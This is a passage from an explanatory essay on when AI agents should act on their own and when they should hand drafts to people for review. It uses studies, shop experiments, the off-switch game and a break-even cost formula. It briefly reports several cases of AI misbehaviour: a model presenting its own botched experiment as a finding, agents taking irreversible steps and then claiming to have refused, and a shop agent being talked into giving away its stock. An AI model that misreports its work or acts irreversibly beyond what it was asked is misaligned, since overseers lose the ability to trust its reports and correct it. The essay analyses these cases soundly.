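Mathematics suits drafts unusually well, though, because the text of a proof is itself the result, with nothing left to carry out. A proposed drug, by contrast, is worth little until somebody makes it and gives it to patients, and a computer can't check in advance whether it will cure them.

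### Code that programmers can reject or revert

Software is the largest field for agents, and programmers were working in drafts long before agents existed. A programmer who wants to change a shared program usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can read and test before merging it into the main version. If a merged change turns out to be bad, they can restore the old code from the version history.

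Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. A model assigned each transcript to one kind of work. Anthropic didn't sort the sessions by reversibility, so the last column of the table adds a rough indication based on the kind of work.

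| Kind of work | Share of sessions | What a session normally produces |
|---|---|---|
| **Writing, fixing and testing code** | 56% | Changed files that programmers can restore |
| **Operating software** | 17% | Changes to running systems, some of them impossible to undo |
| **Planning changes and exploring existing systems** | 14% | A plan or an explanation |
| **Analysing data and writing documents** | 13% | A report, a chart or a presentation |

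On this reading, about five sixths of the sessions were of kinds that normally end in a draft or a reversible change. This is approximate because a coding session can end with the agent deploying the code. The share of sessions spent operating software grew from 14% to 21% over the seven months.

Anthropic estimated the value of each task by comparing it with the prices of freelance jobs. The average value rose by 27% between October and April, with increases of 43% for building new software, 34% for operating software and 32% for fixing it. Anthropic considers these prices a coarse measure, but nothing in them suggests that the gains are concentrated in work on live systems.

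The study provides weaker evidence on whether the drafts were good. Users with at least intermediate knowledge of their subject achieved at least part of what they wanted in 91% to 92% of sessions. Only 28% to 33% of their sessions met the stricter standard, which also required hard evidence such as passing tests or saved code. The true success rate could be anywhere between these figures, since a user who gets what she wants may close the program without leaving that evidence. Drafts also have no value unless somebody uses them, and Anthropic couldn't see whether anybody later used the code.

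*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that programmers had written with Claude Code for 157 open-source projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of similar human pull requests. A little over half of the merged ones needed no further changes. So most of these drafts were good enough to adopt, though many needed more work first. The programmers had presumably discarded the worst drafts before submitting the rest.

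A high acceptance rate doesn't guarantee that anyone saved time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, and accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Today's tools are far better than those of early 2025, so the slowdown no longer applies. The trial still shows that drafts can take more time than they save when a skilled person has to read and discard most of them.

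Agents have since become able to do much more before they hand anything over. In Anthropic's sessions, the agent took about ten actions per instruction on average, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. It could run a test, see it fail and try again, which makes the final draft better than a first attempt. Such an agent falls between a draft-only system and one with access to everything, and it seems to deliver a lot of value.

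*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who started an agent at 10 p.m. and had three pull requests by 5 a.m. He was using a setting in which a second model screens each action and blocks those that look harmful, which lets Claude work nine times longer between interruptions. The agent ran experiments all night without asking for approval, but the pull requests were still proposals.

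The same engineer goes back to checking by hand when Claude reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, doesn't let the agent send emails or chat messages without approval. An engineer at Gusto, which makes payroll software, checks every tool call when the agent works on live infrastructure. Anthropic selected these customer stories to promote a product, so we can't tell from them how common such caution is. But even these enthusiastic users of an autonomous setting had a person check the steps that are hardest to undo, and they still found the agent very useful.

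### Suggestions to support workers and doctors

The best-known study of suggestions, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), covers 5,172 customer support workers at a software company that introduced an AI assistant to different workers at different times. During chats, the assistant suggested replies that workers could use, edit or ignore. The researchers compared workers who already had the assistant with those who didn't yet, and estimated that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15%. Less experienced and less skilled workers gained the most. The best workers became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell a little.

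The 15% figure is also dated. The final paper appeared in 2025, but the assistant dates from 2020 and 2021 and used a model from the GPT-3 family. The worker still had to conduct the whole chat, and many suggestions were only a phrase or a link. An agent that looks up the order, works out the answer and writes the full reply leaves the worker much less to do, so the gain from drafts should now be larger.

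Trials in medicine were less encouraging. Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) studied doctors at UC San Diego Health whose software offered AI-written draft replies to patients' messages. The doctors spent 21.8% more time reading, wrote replies that were 17.9% longer, and replied no faster. Garcia and colleagues (2024) followed 162 clinicians at Stanford, who used about 20% of the drafts they received. They didn't save time either, though they reported feeling less burdened and less exhausted.

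By this formula, drafts save little time when doctors rarely use them. Suppose a doctor needs three minutes to write a reply and half a minute to read a draft. If she uses one draft in five, she saves an average of 0.2 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.1 minutes, or six seconds, per message. If she uses nine in ten, she saves 2.2 minutes. The early drafts often lacked what the doctor knew about the patient, and a model that can read the whole medical record might do much better.

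A newer trial found a small gain for a related kind of draft. An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and writes a note, which the physician corrects and signs. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual routine. One scribe cut the time physicians spent on each note by 9.5% relative to the control group, while the other made no clear difference.

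These results weaken the claim that drafts deliver most of the value, but they don't show that direct execution would deliver more. A doctor who rejects four out of five drafts usually has a reason. If the software had sent them all, she would have saved the time spent reading them, but her patients would have received replies she didn't want to send. Better drafts would help with or without her review, while removing her review would help only if the drafts were already good.

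### Many drafts still need a person to finish them

Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested how close models are to finishing work without help. Its staff gave models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by the standard they apply to employees. In the November round, none of the six models tested met that standard on any task (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

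In an earlier round in October, the best two models met an average of 65% of the requirements. As Hong, Burnham and Bye explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), that doesn't mean they did 65% of the work, because the requirements they missed may have been the hard ones. If an employee had submitted those outputs, Epoch would have rejected every one or sent it back for revision.

GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the length limit for their answers too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A researcher who reads this as a draft can raise the limit and run the experiment again. If the agent had published it, other people might have relied on a false result.

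Epoch's test is therefore a stronger argument against direct execution than against drafts. But the value of drafts is still limited, because the person checking them has to know enough to notice such a mistake.

The value of a draft can jump once drafts regularly meet the standard. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time. Its staff now partly automate that step in their daily work. When the charts needed repairs, an employee had to study each one and redo parts of it. Now more of the charts are acceptable (a higher p), and a glance may be enough to check them (a lower c).

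Freelance work shows a similar trend. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real projects, such as architectural drawings, animations and web apps, and human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result. When the index started in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The newest models do substantially better, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. A client can refuse a bad drawing, so an agent can do the whole job on these projects without doing anything irreversible.

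### What happens when agents do the work themselves

Intercom, which makes customer-service software, moved from suggestions to direct execution. The first AI features it released in early 2023 helped support workers summarise conversations and reword their replies. A few months later it introduced Fin, an agent that answers customers directly. By late 2025, Intercom said Fin resolved an average of about two thirds of conversations.

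If that figure is right, a support team has to handle only a third of its former conversations and could serve up to three times as many customers. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, AI suggestions raised output by 15%, but it's not fair to compare that directly with Fin's much larger figure. Fin uses much newer models and mostly resolves the easier questions, so the remaining third takes people longer than average. Intercom also counts a conversation as resolved if the customer leaves without asking for more help, and some of those customers may have given up.

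Still, some of the gap is probably real. Support consists of many short conversations, and paying a person to read each one before the reply goes out remains a large part of the cost. Most support mistakes are also cheap to compensate, so a company can let the agent reply without review and see how well it does.

Running a shop involves more kinds of action. In Project Vend, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs let Claude, under the name Claudius, manage a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money during the first phase, in 2025. Its steepest loss came from buying metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. Claudius also gave out discount codes too freely, and was offering them again within days of announcing that it would stop.

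The second phase went better. Anthropic used newer models, gave Claudius software for keeping track of customers, and made it check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The business expanded to New York and London, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. But Anthropic still saw a wide gap between a capable agent and a completely robust one. For example, Claudius was willing to agree months in advance to buy onions at a fixed price, until an employee pointed out that US law forbids this. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* also lists legal problems and manipulation by customers as the main remaining obstacles.

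Customers who set out to manipulate such an agent can get goods for free. Wall Street Journal journalists persuaded a similar one in their newsroom to give away all its stock, including a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, according to PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026).

Later ventures by Andon Labs have had mixed results. It gave one agent a lease, a budget and full authority over a café in Stockholm, and business was brisk after two weeks, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A store in San Francisco was losing money quickly in September, according to an SFGate report summarised in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, agents devise and run real businesses. Eight of these made 11 sales between them and lost a total of $1,142, though others may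 have done better.

Agents do much better at the same kind of work in a simulation. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, starting with $500. GPT-6 Astra finished with an average of about $15,500 over five runs. But a simulation can't include every trick that journalists in a newsroom will think of, so success there is weak evidence that an agent can be trusted with real money.

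All these losses were small because the owners limited the budgets. The shops are close to Christiano's low-stakes setting, and Project Vend improved much as one would expect there. Anthropic saw the mistakes, changed the system and lost less the next time, so direct execution is a reasonable experiment for a snack shop. But an employee who compared cost and price before each special order would have prevented the loss on the cubes in under a minute. Anthropic didn't run a second shop in which Claudius only proposed orders and prices, so we don't know whether drafts would have earned more than direct execution.

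### Comparing drafts and execution on the same task

A clean comparison would give the same model the same tasks twice, once with a person who adopts its proposals and once working alone. Anthropic's work with a robot dog comes fairly close, and its results changed within a year.

In August 2025, two teams of Anthropic employees with no robotics expertise tried to make a robot perform a series of tasks. Only one team could use Claude Opus 4.1, and that team got more done and worked faster. The organisers had also tried Opus 4.1 without people, and it got stuck on the first step, connecting to the robot. That model was clearly more useful advising people than acting alone.

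By June 2026, the order had reversed. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7, working alone, was about 20 times faster than the fastest human team on all the tasks that the teams had completed. But the model had also changed, so we can't attribute the whole speed-up to the absence of people. A team with Opus 4.7 might also have been many times faster than the 2025 teams, though probably slower than the model alone, since typing in the model's commands for it takes time and adds nothing.

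Older research found a pattern that fits both results. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse on average when the AI was better. Gwern's chess players likewise went from improving their programs' results to worsening them as the programs got better.

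Like those chess games, the experiments mostly measured average performance, so they can't show whether a reviewer would stop a rare disaster. The robot experiment has the same limit. Speed is useful when a failed attempt just means starting again, but much less useful if the robot could hurt somebody.

### Short tasks lose the most

The formula from the start of this section helps identify tasks where drafts are a poor substitute for direct execution. The next table applies it to four tasks, using invented but plausible times and assuming that 95% of drafts are usable. The last column compares the time saved by drafts with the time saved by an agent that does the whole task itself and never makes a mistake. Assuming no mistakes overstates the benefit of direct execution.

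| Task | Time without AI | Time to check the draft | Time to carry it out | Share of the saving that a draft captures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Preparing a supply contract** | 10 hours | 30 minutes | 1 minute | 90% |
| **Answering a customer's complaint** | 5 minutes | 30 seconds | almost none | 85% |
| **Telling a customer where her parcel is** | 1 minute | 30 seconds | almost none | 45% |
| **Driving a passenger across town** | 30 minutes | almost none | 30 minutes | about 0% |

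Drafts work best for long tasks with a short last step. Someone who can check a contract in a twentieth of the time it takes to write one can keep up with the output of 20 people. Research papers, designs, financial analyses and most code also take much longer to produce than to check. An agent that leaves the final step of these tasks to a person is nearly as useful as one that takes it itself, provided that the person really reads the draft.

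Drafts lose about half their value when the task is so short that checking it takes nearly as long as doing it. If the kitchenware company gets 1,000 questions a day about parcels, spending half a minute checking each drafted reply would take one employee more than eight hours, a full working day. Automating these replies is valuable largely because nobody has to read them before they go out.

Much of this work does little harm when it goes wrong. If the agent gives a customer the wrong delivery date, she is annoyed and the company apologises. The company can let the agent answer such questions alone because it can recover from the mistakes. It then gives up only a small part of the agent's total value by reserving the consequential and irreversible steps for people.

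But a short, frequent task can also be dangerous. Resetting a customer's password takes about as long as looking up a parcel, and a wrong reset can give a thief access to the account. Checking each reset would use up much of the time the agent saves, but skipping the check would be a serious risk.

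## When is it worth letting an agent act instead of propose?

Whether a company should check every password reset depends on how the cost of the checks compares with the harm they prevent. The same comparison applies to any action an agent could either take or propose.

### The break-even rule

Suppose the kitchenware company's agent is about to reset a customer's password. The comparison needs six quantities:

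- p is the chance that the action is wrong, here because the request comes from a thief.
- B is the benefit if the action is right.
- L is the loss if it is wrong.
- c is the cost of a review.
- d is the cost of the delay that the review causes.
- q is the catch rate, the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.

If the agent acts directly, the average value of an action is

(1 − p)B − pL

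If an employee reviews the action first, the company suffers the loss only when the reviewer misses a mistake, but it pays for the review and the delay every time:

(1 − p)B − p(1 − q)L − c − d

The difference between the two is pqL − c − d, so review pays when

pqL > c + d

B drops out because the company gets the benefit either way. But B still matters in deciding whether to act at all. Not acting at all is worth zero, so it is best when both of the other values are negative.

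Suppose 2% of the resets would go to thieves. Each review costs two dollars in employee time and another four dollars because the delay makes some customers give up on their orders. If the reviewer catches 90% of the thieves, review saves money when a wrong reset costs more than 6/(0.02 × 0.9), or about 333 dollars. If the reviewer catches only 13.6%, the catch rate in an experiment described later, that threshold rises to about 2,206 dollars.

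The threshold rises to 2,206 dollars because the review achieves less. The action is as dangerous as before, so the higher threshold doesn't mean that direct execution is safe up to that amount. The next table shows the average value of one reset for three kinds of account if a correct reset is worth 10 dollars.

| Loss from a wrong reset | Direct execution | Review that catches 90% | Review that catches 13.6% |
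|---|---|---|---|
| **$100 (ordinary customer)** | +$7.80 | +$3.60 | +$2.07 |
| **$1,000 (small wholesaler)** | −$10.20 | +$1.80 | −$13.48 |
| **$3,000 (large wholesaler)** | −$50.20 | −$2.20 | −$48.04 |

The agent should reset ordinary customers' passwords by itself. For small wholesalers, resets are worthwhile if a good reviewer checks them. If only the weak reviewer is available, letting the agent act alone is better than review but still loses 10 dollars per request, so the company should not offer these resets until it has a better check. For large wholesalers, even weak review is better than none, but every option in the row loses money.

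The rule also omits two effects of review. A reviewer may reject a share f of good actions, which costs (1 − p)fB. If f is 5%, the threshold for the good reviewer rises from 333 to about 361 dollars. But a reviewer who corrects a bad action instead of just stopping it adds value.

If the action is reversible, L shrinks to the cost of repair. When the agent files an email in the wrong folder and an employee can move it back for two dollars' worth of time, a six-dollar review isn't worth it. But L is this small only if somebody notices the error in time. Suppose the email is a lawyer's letter, and missing its deadline costs 500 dollars. If employees find 90% of misfiled letters in time, the average loss per misfiled letter is about 52 dollars, and the agent can file without review. If they find only 20%, the average loss is about 400 dollars, and a review by someone who catches 90% of the errors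 is worth its cost.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

This kind of reasoning is older than language models. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, a Microsoft program that read the email a user had just opened and estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule a meeting. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked her, or opened her calendar and filled in an appointment.

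Horvitz assigns each outcome a value from 0 to 1 and picks the option with the highest average value. The values below are invented.

| | The user wants the service | The user doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| **Act** | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| **Ask** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Do nothing** | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the probability that the user wants the service is g, the average value of acting is g, of asking is 0.7 + 0.2g, and of doing nothing is 0.8 − 0.4g. Doing nothing is therefore best when g is below about 17%, asking is best from there to 87.5%, and acting is best above that. An interruption is more annoying when the user is concentrating, so the program should then be surer before it acts. When she is in a hurry, failing to help is worse, so the program can act when it is less sure.

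LookOut's mistakes were harmless because the user could edit the appointment before saving it. Suppose the program instead sent the invitation straight to an important client, and an unwanted invitation was worth −10 on the same scale. The threshold for acting would rise from 87.5% to about 99.1%, while the threshold for asking would stay at 17%. An agent should therefore ask more often when an action is irreversible, but it can still offer help as often as before.

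*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) extends Horvitz's scheme to agents built on language models. It adds an "assist" option, in which the agent offers a suggestion or a draft, and takes into account the drawbacks of interruptions, questions, lost privacy, and wrong actions or their rollback. The agent may not act when its authorisation is unknown, however valuable the action looks.

Developers often use a cruder rule. Under the one in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent should turn to a person if its chance of success is below a threshold, if the action is irreversible, or if the cost exceeds a budget. This would waste an employee's time by sending her the two-dollar postage label. But the rule works better than the break-even formula when an agent is wrongly confident, because the agent still has to ask before an irreversible action.

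### What a person's veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when an agent that wants to help a person should let that person stop it. The agent doesn't know how valuable its action would be to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the person to allow the action or switch the agent off.

Suppose the agent proposes a purchase that has a 90% chance of gaining the company 10 dollars and a 10% chance of losing it 50. Buying at once is worth 9 − 5 = 4 dollars on average. If an employee who always recognises bad purchases reviews it first, the average rises to 9 dollars, before counting the cost of the review and the delay. If that cost is more than the 5 dollars gained, the company does better to let the agent buy without review, even though the employee never makes a mistake.

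Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational person never makes the result worse, if asking has no drawbacks of its own. Deferring makes the result better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad, because the person's decision carries information about which it is.

However, the value of deferring can turn negative when people make mistakes. If the employee misjudges 20% of purchases, good and bad alike, deferring adds only $2.20 per purchase. At 40%, it loses 60 cents per purchase because she rejects so many good ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where giving the passenger an off switch would be irresponsible. Their model of human error assumes that people make mistakes mainly when little is at stake, which is optimistic for reviewers who approve requests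 out of habit.

Making an agent more uncertain gives it more reason to defer, but can also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found this when they simulated agents that were more uncertain than their evidence warranted, especially when the agents had many actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) likewise concludes that an agent that is too uncertain asks so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

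Whether to let an agent act also depends on what the agent and the person each know. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a rational agent has no reason to defer if it sees everything the person sees. An employee reviewing a purchase may therefore add little if they have read only the agent's summary, but a lot if they have just spoken to the supplier. This result assumes the agent shares the person's goals and draws the right conclusions from what it sees. If the agent reasons badly, a second opinion based on the same facts can still help.

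### Option value

Employee review and waiting are both ways to get more information before committing to an action. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

Suppose the agent can order a pallet of glass lids for 100 dollars. Next month's sales will show whether the lids are worth 150 dollars or 50, which are equally likely. If the agent buys now and can't return them, the company either gains or loses 50 dollars, for an average of zero. If the agent waits and buys only if the lids prove to be worth 150 dollars, the company gains 50 dollars half the time and otherwise loses nothing, for an average gain of 25 dollars.

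A full right of return is worth the same 25 dollars, because the company can keep the lids after good news and send them back after bad news. *Expandability, Reversibility, and Optimal Capacity Choice* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1997) describes a reversible investment as including an option to pull out, which irreversibility removes. A compensable purchase falls in between. If returning the lids carries a 20 dollar fee, the average gain is 15 dollars, and if the fee is 50 dollars or more, the right to return them is worthless.

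The idea comes partly from environmental economics. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked how uncertainty should affect decisions that permanently change the environment. In their example, the authorities can preserve an untouched redwood forest or open it to logging. If they preserve it, they can still log it later, but they can't undo logging. They should therefore reduce the expected benefits of logging to reflect the loss of that choice.

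In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages choose irreversible options too often, even if they don't mind risk. An agent that orders the lids whenever their average value exceeds their price makes the same mistake.

Waiting can also lose more than it gains. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, imagines a factory that costs 800 dollars and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for 100 dollars now, and from next year the price will be either 150 or 50 dollars permanently, with equal chances. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth 300 dollars on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth 386 dollars. If the factory cost less than 642 dollars, the company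 should build at once, because the income lost by waiting would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price. It should also build the 800-dollar factory at once if the opportunity were about to disappear.

Economists measure the value of waiting in two ways. Arrow and Fisher measure what the decision-maker gains from learning while the choice stays open. Dixit and Pindyck measure the net gain from keeping it open. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, showed that the two measures differ, although Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, had argued that they were equivalent. In the factory example, learning the price is worth about 114 dollars to a company that waits. The year's delay costs about 27 dollars, which leaves a net gain of 86 dollars after rounding. The break-even rule has the same structure,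 with pqL as the gain from finding mistakes and c + d as the cost of finding them.

Fisher also makes clear that waiting has option value only if the decision-maker learns something and can still act on it. Drafting an order gives an employee time to learn more about the lids before placing it. If nobody learns anything during the week the draft sits in the employee's inbox, or nobody reads the draft, waiting only delays the order.

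### Doing nothing can be irreversible too

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out a difficulty for anyone who wants to avoid irreversible steps. He observes that every loss is in a sense irreversible, because nobody can get time back. If a government delays an oil project by five years, nobody gets the oil in those years. Climate policy involves lasting losses on both sides, since greenhouse gases stay in the atmosphere for centuries and money spent on cutting emissions is gone for good. Sunstein calls such cases "irreversibilities, not irreversibility". In an earlier essay, he argued that taking precautions against every risk would forbid every possible step, "including no step at all".

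This means refusing or waiting isn't automatically the safe choice for an agent. Suppose the company's agent notices at three in the morning that somebody seems to be copying customer records through an employee's account. It is 98% sure this is theft. It can lock the account immediately or wake the manager, who will need 20 minutes to check.

If the agent locks the account wrongly, the employee loses a night's work worth 500 dollars. With a 2% chance of error, even a perfect review would save only 10 dollars on average. A real theft would do 1,000 dollars of damage a minute, so waiting for the review would cost an average of 19,600 dollars. The agent should therefore lock the account. Locking is also easier to undo than waiting, because the manager can unlock the account later but nobody can retrieve stolen records.

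There is still a case for caution despite Sunstein's point, because the losses from waiting and from acting are seldom equal. If a draft reply waits overnight, the company loses a night, but if the agent accepts a ruinous contract, the company may lose everything. The break-even rule can handle these cases if d includes the lasting harm from delay and B includes the harm the action prevents.

### Where the rule breaks down

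The formula needs accurate numbers, and p is often the hardest to know. As with Utah's acne prescriptions, a clean record isn't enough to determine it. After 500 resets without a thief, p could still be as high as 0.6%, and review with a 90% catch rate would then pay whenever a wrong reset costs more than about $1,111.

Asking the agent for its own estimate is risky. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight language models on records of human decisions, such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or pass the case to a person. If the reviewer is always right and delay adds no loss of its own, the model should act when its chance of being right is at least 1 − c/L, which is the break-even rule in another form.

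The models' actual thresholds varied widely. GPT-5-mini became more likely to act than to ask at an accuracy of about 53%, while others mostly asked even when they were over 90% accurate. Models also overestimated their accuracy in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and condition. Overestimates can be expensive. If a wrong action costs 500 dollars and the agent estimates its error rate at 1%, the six-dollar review that catches 90% of errors seems to cost more than it saves. If the error rate is actually 5%, skipping the review costs the company an extra 16.50 dollars per action.

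Developers can teach a model to do this arithmetic. When the researchers gave GPT-5-mini more time to reason and told it that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking, its share of correct decisions rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. They also trained another small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to calculate the expected loss in writing, and it then chose correctly almost every time. But both models received an accuracy figure with each case. Without that figure, the trained model made up its own, and its score fell to about 84%. An agent that has learned the rule can therefore still choose wrongly if its accuracy figure is wrong.

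Even a good estimate helps only if the agent makes it before taking an irreversible step. If a traveller asks an agent to cancel her flight and book a window seat on the next one, the agent should check that a window seat is available before it cancels anything. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents hold back when they should, found that some take the irreversible step first and then claim to have refused the task.

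The catch rate, q, can also change. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed approval requests can make people review less carefully. If the company sends every harmless reset to the same employee, q may drop for dangerous resets. Reviewing fewer actions could then prevent more harm.

Errors can also build on each other. An agent that records a wrong price may use it in the next 20 offers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models this by letting the harm grow with a, the share of actions that nobody reviews. The average cost per action is

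(1 − a)c + ah(1 + βa)

Here h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action and β measures how strongly errors spread. If errors don't spread, the company should review every action when h exceeds the review cost c, and otherwise none. If they do spread, reviewing only some actions can be best. For example, if h is a third of c and β is about 1.28, the agent should take 78% of its actions without review. This costs only about 3% less than reviewing nothing, so finding the exact share matters little in this example.

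The danger is greater when many copies of an agent fail at the same time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each takes one action a day with a 2% chance of a 300-dollar error. The average loss is 6,000 dollars a day. If the errors are independent, the loss stays between about 3,000 and 9,000 dollars on nearly every day. If the copies share a flaw that makes them all fail together, the company loses nothing on 98% of days and 300,000 dollars on the other 2%. The break-even rule gives the same result in both cases, although the second could bankrupt the company.

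Copies of one model tend to fail together. In a simulated prediction market, *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies contributed only as much forecasting power as about 1.4 independent forecasters. Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, since a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. The figures therefore don't measure how often agents would make the same mistake with a tool, but they are a reason to doubt that a second AI model will catch what the first one missed.

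The rule also considers only average losses, which is a problem with the 5-million-dollar contract. If a 50-cent review catches 13.6% of the one-in-a-million replies that would bind the company to the contract, it prevents 68 cents of expected loss. The review is worth its price, but 86.4% of the risk remains. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) therefore adds a second condition for agents that rely on stored information. The expected loss must be low enough to justify acting, and the probability of serious harm must stay below a fixed cap. If the company set the cap at one in ten million, the risk would exceed it with or without this review.

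Some losses have no sensible price. Sunstein argues that people who mourn an extinct species don't think of the loss as a sum of money, and the same is true of a death or a betrayed secret. A company can still put a large number in the formula, but the result then depends mainly on the number it chose.

The company may also leave out losses that fall on other people. Suppose a wrong reset costs the company 200 dollars and the customer 5,000. With the good reviewer, the threshold is 333 dollars, so the company saves money by skipping the review, even though the combined loss of 5,200 dollars is far above the threshold. Unless liability or the fear of losing customers makes the company count the customer's loss, it can follow the rule correctly and still let the agent act when it shouldn't.

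## Can engineering make irreversible actions recoverable?

The damage from a wrong action depends partly on the systems around the agent. Deleting the wrong file may destroy a year's records, but if deleted files go to a backup folder for 30 days, the mistake wastes only a few minutes. Companies can therefore lower L, the loss in the break-even rule, without changing the agent. Most of the techniques are older than AI agents. They work well inside systems that the company controls, but much less well once an action has reached somebody else.

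### Copies and snapshots

An agent can work on a copy of the company's data, which an employee later merges into the live version. Suppose it reprices 2,000 products in a copy of the kitchenware company's catalogue. If it misplaces a decimal point, the employee can correct the price before any customer sees it. But the new prices don't take effect until the merge, and if a colleague edits the live catalogue in the meantime, somebody has to reconcile the two versions. Working on a copy also doesn't reveal effects outside the data, such as how customers will react to the new prices.

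The company can save a snapshot of the live system before letting the agent change it directly. Restoring an hourly snapshot loses up to an hour of orders. More frequent snapshots reduce that loss but take up more storage. The agent must not have permission to delete snapshots, because one error could then destroy both the data and its backups. Restoring a snapshot can also erase colleagues' later work, as Waghmare and Sufi found in their tests on files and databases.

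Snapshots can make an agent more successful as well as safer. In Yu, Yao and colleagues' *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), software saves the environment and the agent's context before every action, and a reviewing model periodically checks whether the agent has gone wrong. If it has, the software returns to the latest snapshot that avoids the problem, and the agent tries again with a summary of what failed. This raised the average success rate by up to 6.57 percentage points across three benchmarks. The method works only when software can fully restore the environment, which rules out most tasks involving an email account.

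Many agent frameworks now include something similar. *MatOS* (2026) lists LangGraph, which can recover or branch from saved checkpoints, and DeepSeek Harness, which keeps a permanent log of events for recovery and replay. These features restore the agent's own progress but can't withdraw an email it sent along the way.

### Delays, escrow, staged releases and caps

An outbox that holds every email for ten minutes makes sending reversible for ten minutes. A person or program has to look for mistakes during that time, and every customer has to wait. The delay also protects only the most recent emails. Suppose the agent sends 1,000 emails over an eight-hour day, and an employee discovers in the afternoon that it has been quoting the wrong return deadline since morning. About 21 emails are still in the outbox, but the earlier ones have already gone to customers. Often the first sign of a mistake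 is a complaint from a customer who has already read the email.

In escrow, a third party holds a payment until the seller meets agreed conditions. If the agent orders $12,000 worth of pans from a fraudulent manufacturer, the company gets its money back when no pans arrive. Both sides have to accept the arrangement, somebody has to pay the third party's fee, and an honest manufacturer waits longer for its money. Escrow protects only against problems the conditions cover. If the agent orders the wrong pans and the manufacturer delivers them as ordered, the third party releases the payment to the manufacturer.

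A staged release shows a change to a small share of users first. It needs a system that can run two versions at once, and it delays the benefit for everyone else. It usually catches common faults but often misses rare ones. If the company's website has 10,000 visitors a day and 1% of them get the agent's new checkout page, a fault that double-charges one visitor in 1,000 has a 90% chance of affecting nobody on the first day. Staging also doesn't help with errors that cause harm as soon as one person sees them, such as a page that displays another customer's address.

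A cap limits how much damage an error can do. If the company caps each refund at 50 dollars, 1,000 wrong refunds can still cost it 50,000 dollars, so it also needs a daily limit shared by all copies of the agent. Legitimate refunds above the cap have to wait for an employee. Caps work only where software can identify the amount. It can do this in a refund form, but not reliably in an email that promises a discount in plain words.

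Separating customers' systems limits damage in a similar way. *ANI-Gamut* (2026) describes a small pilot with agents that configure computer networks. Better tools made the agents more reliable but didn't change how often they damaged other customers' connections. The damage stayed contained because the network already kept each customer's traffic separate.

### Sagas: undoing a sequence of steps

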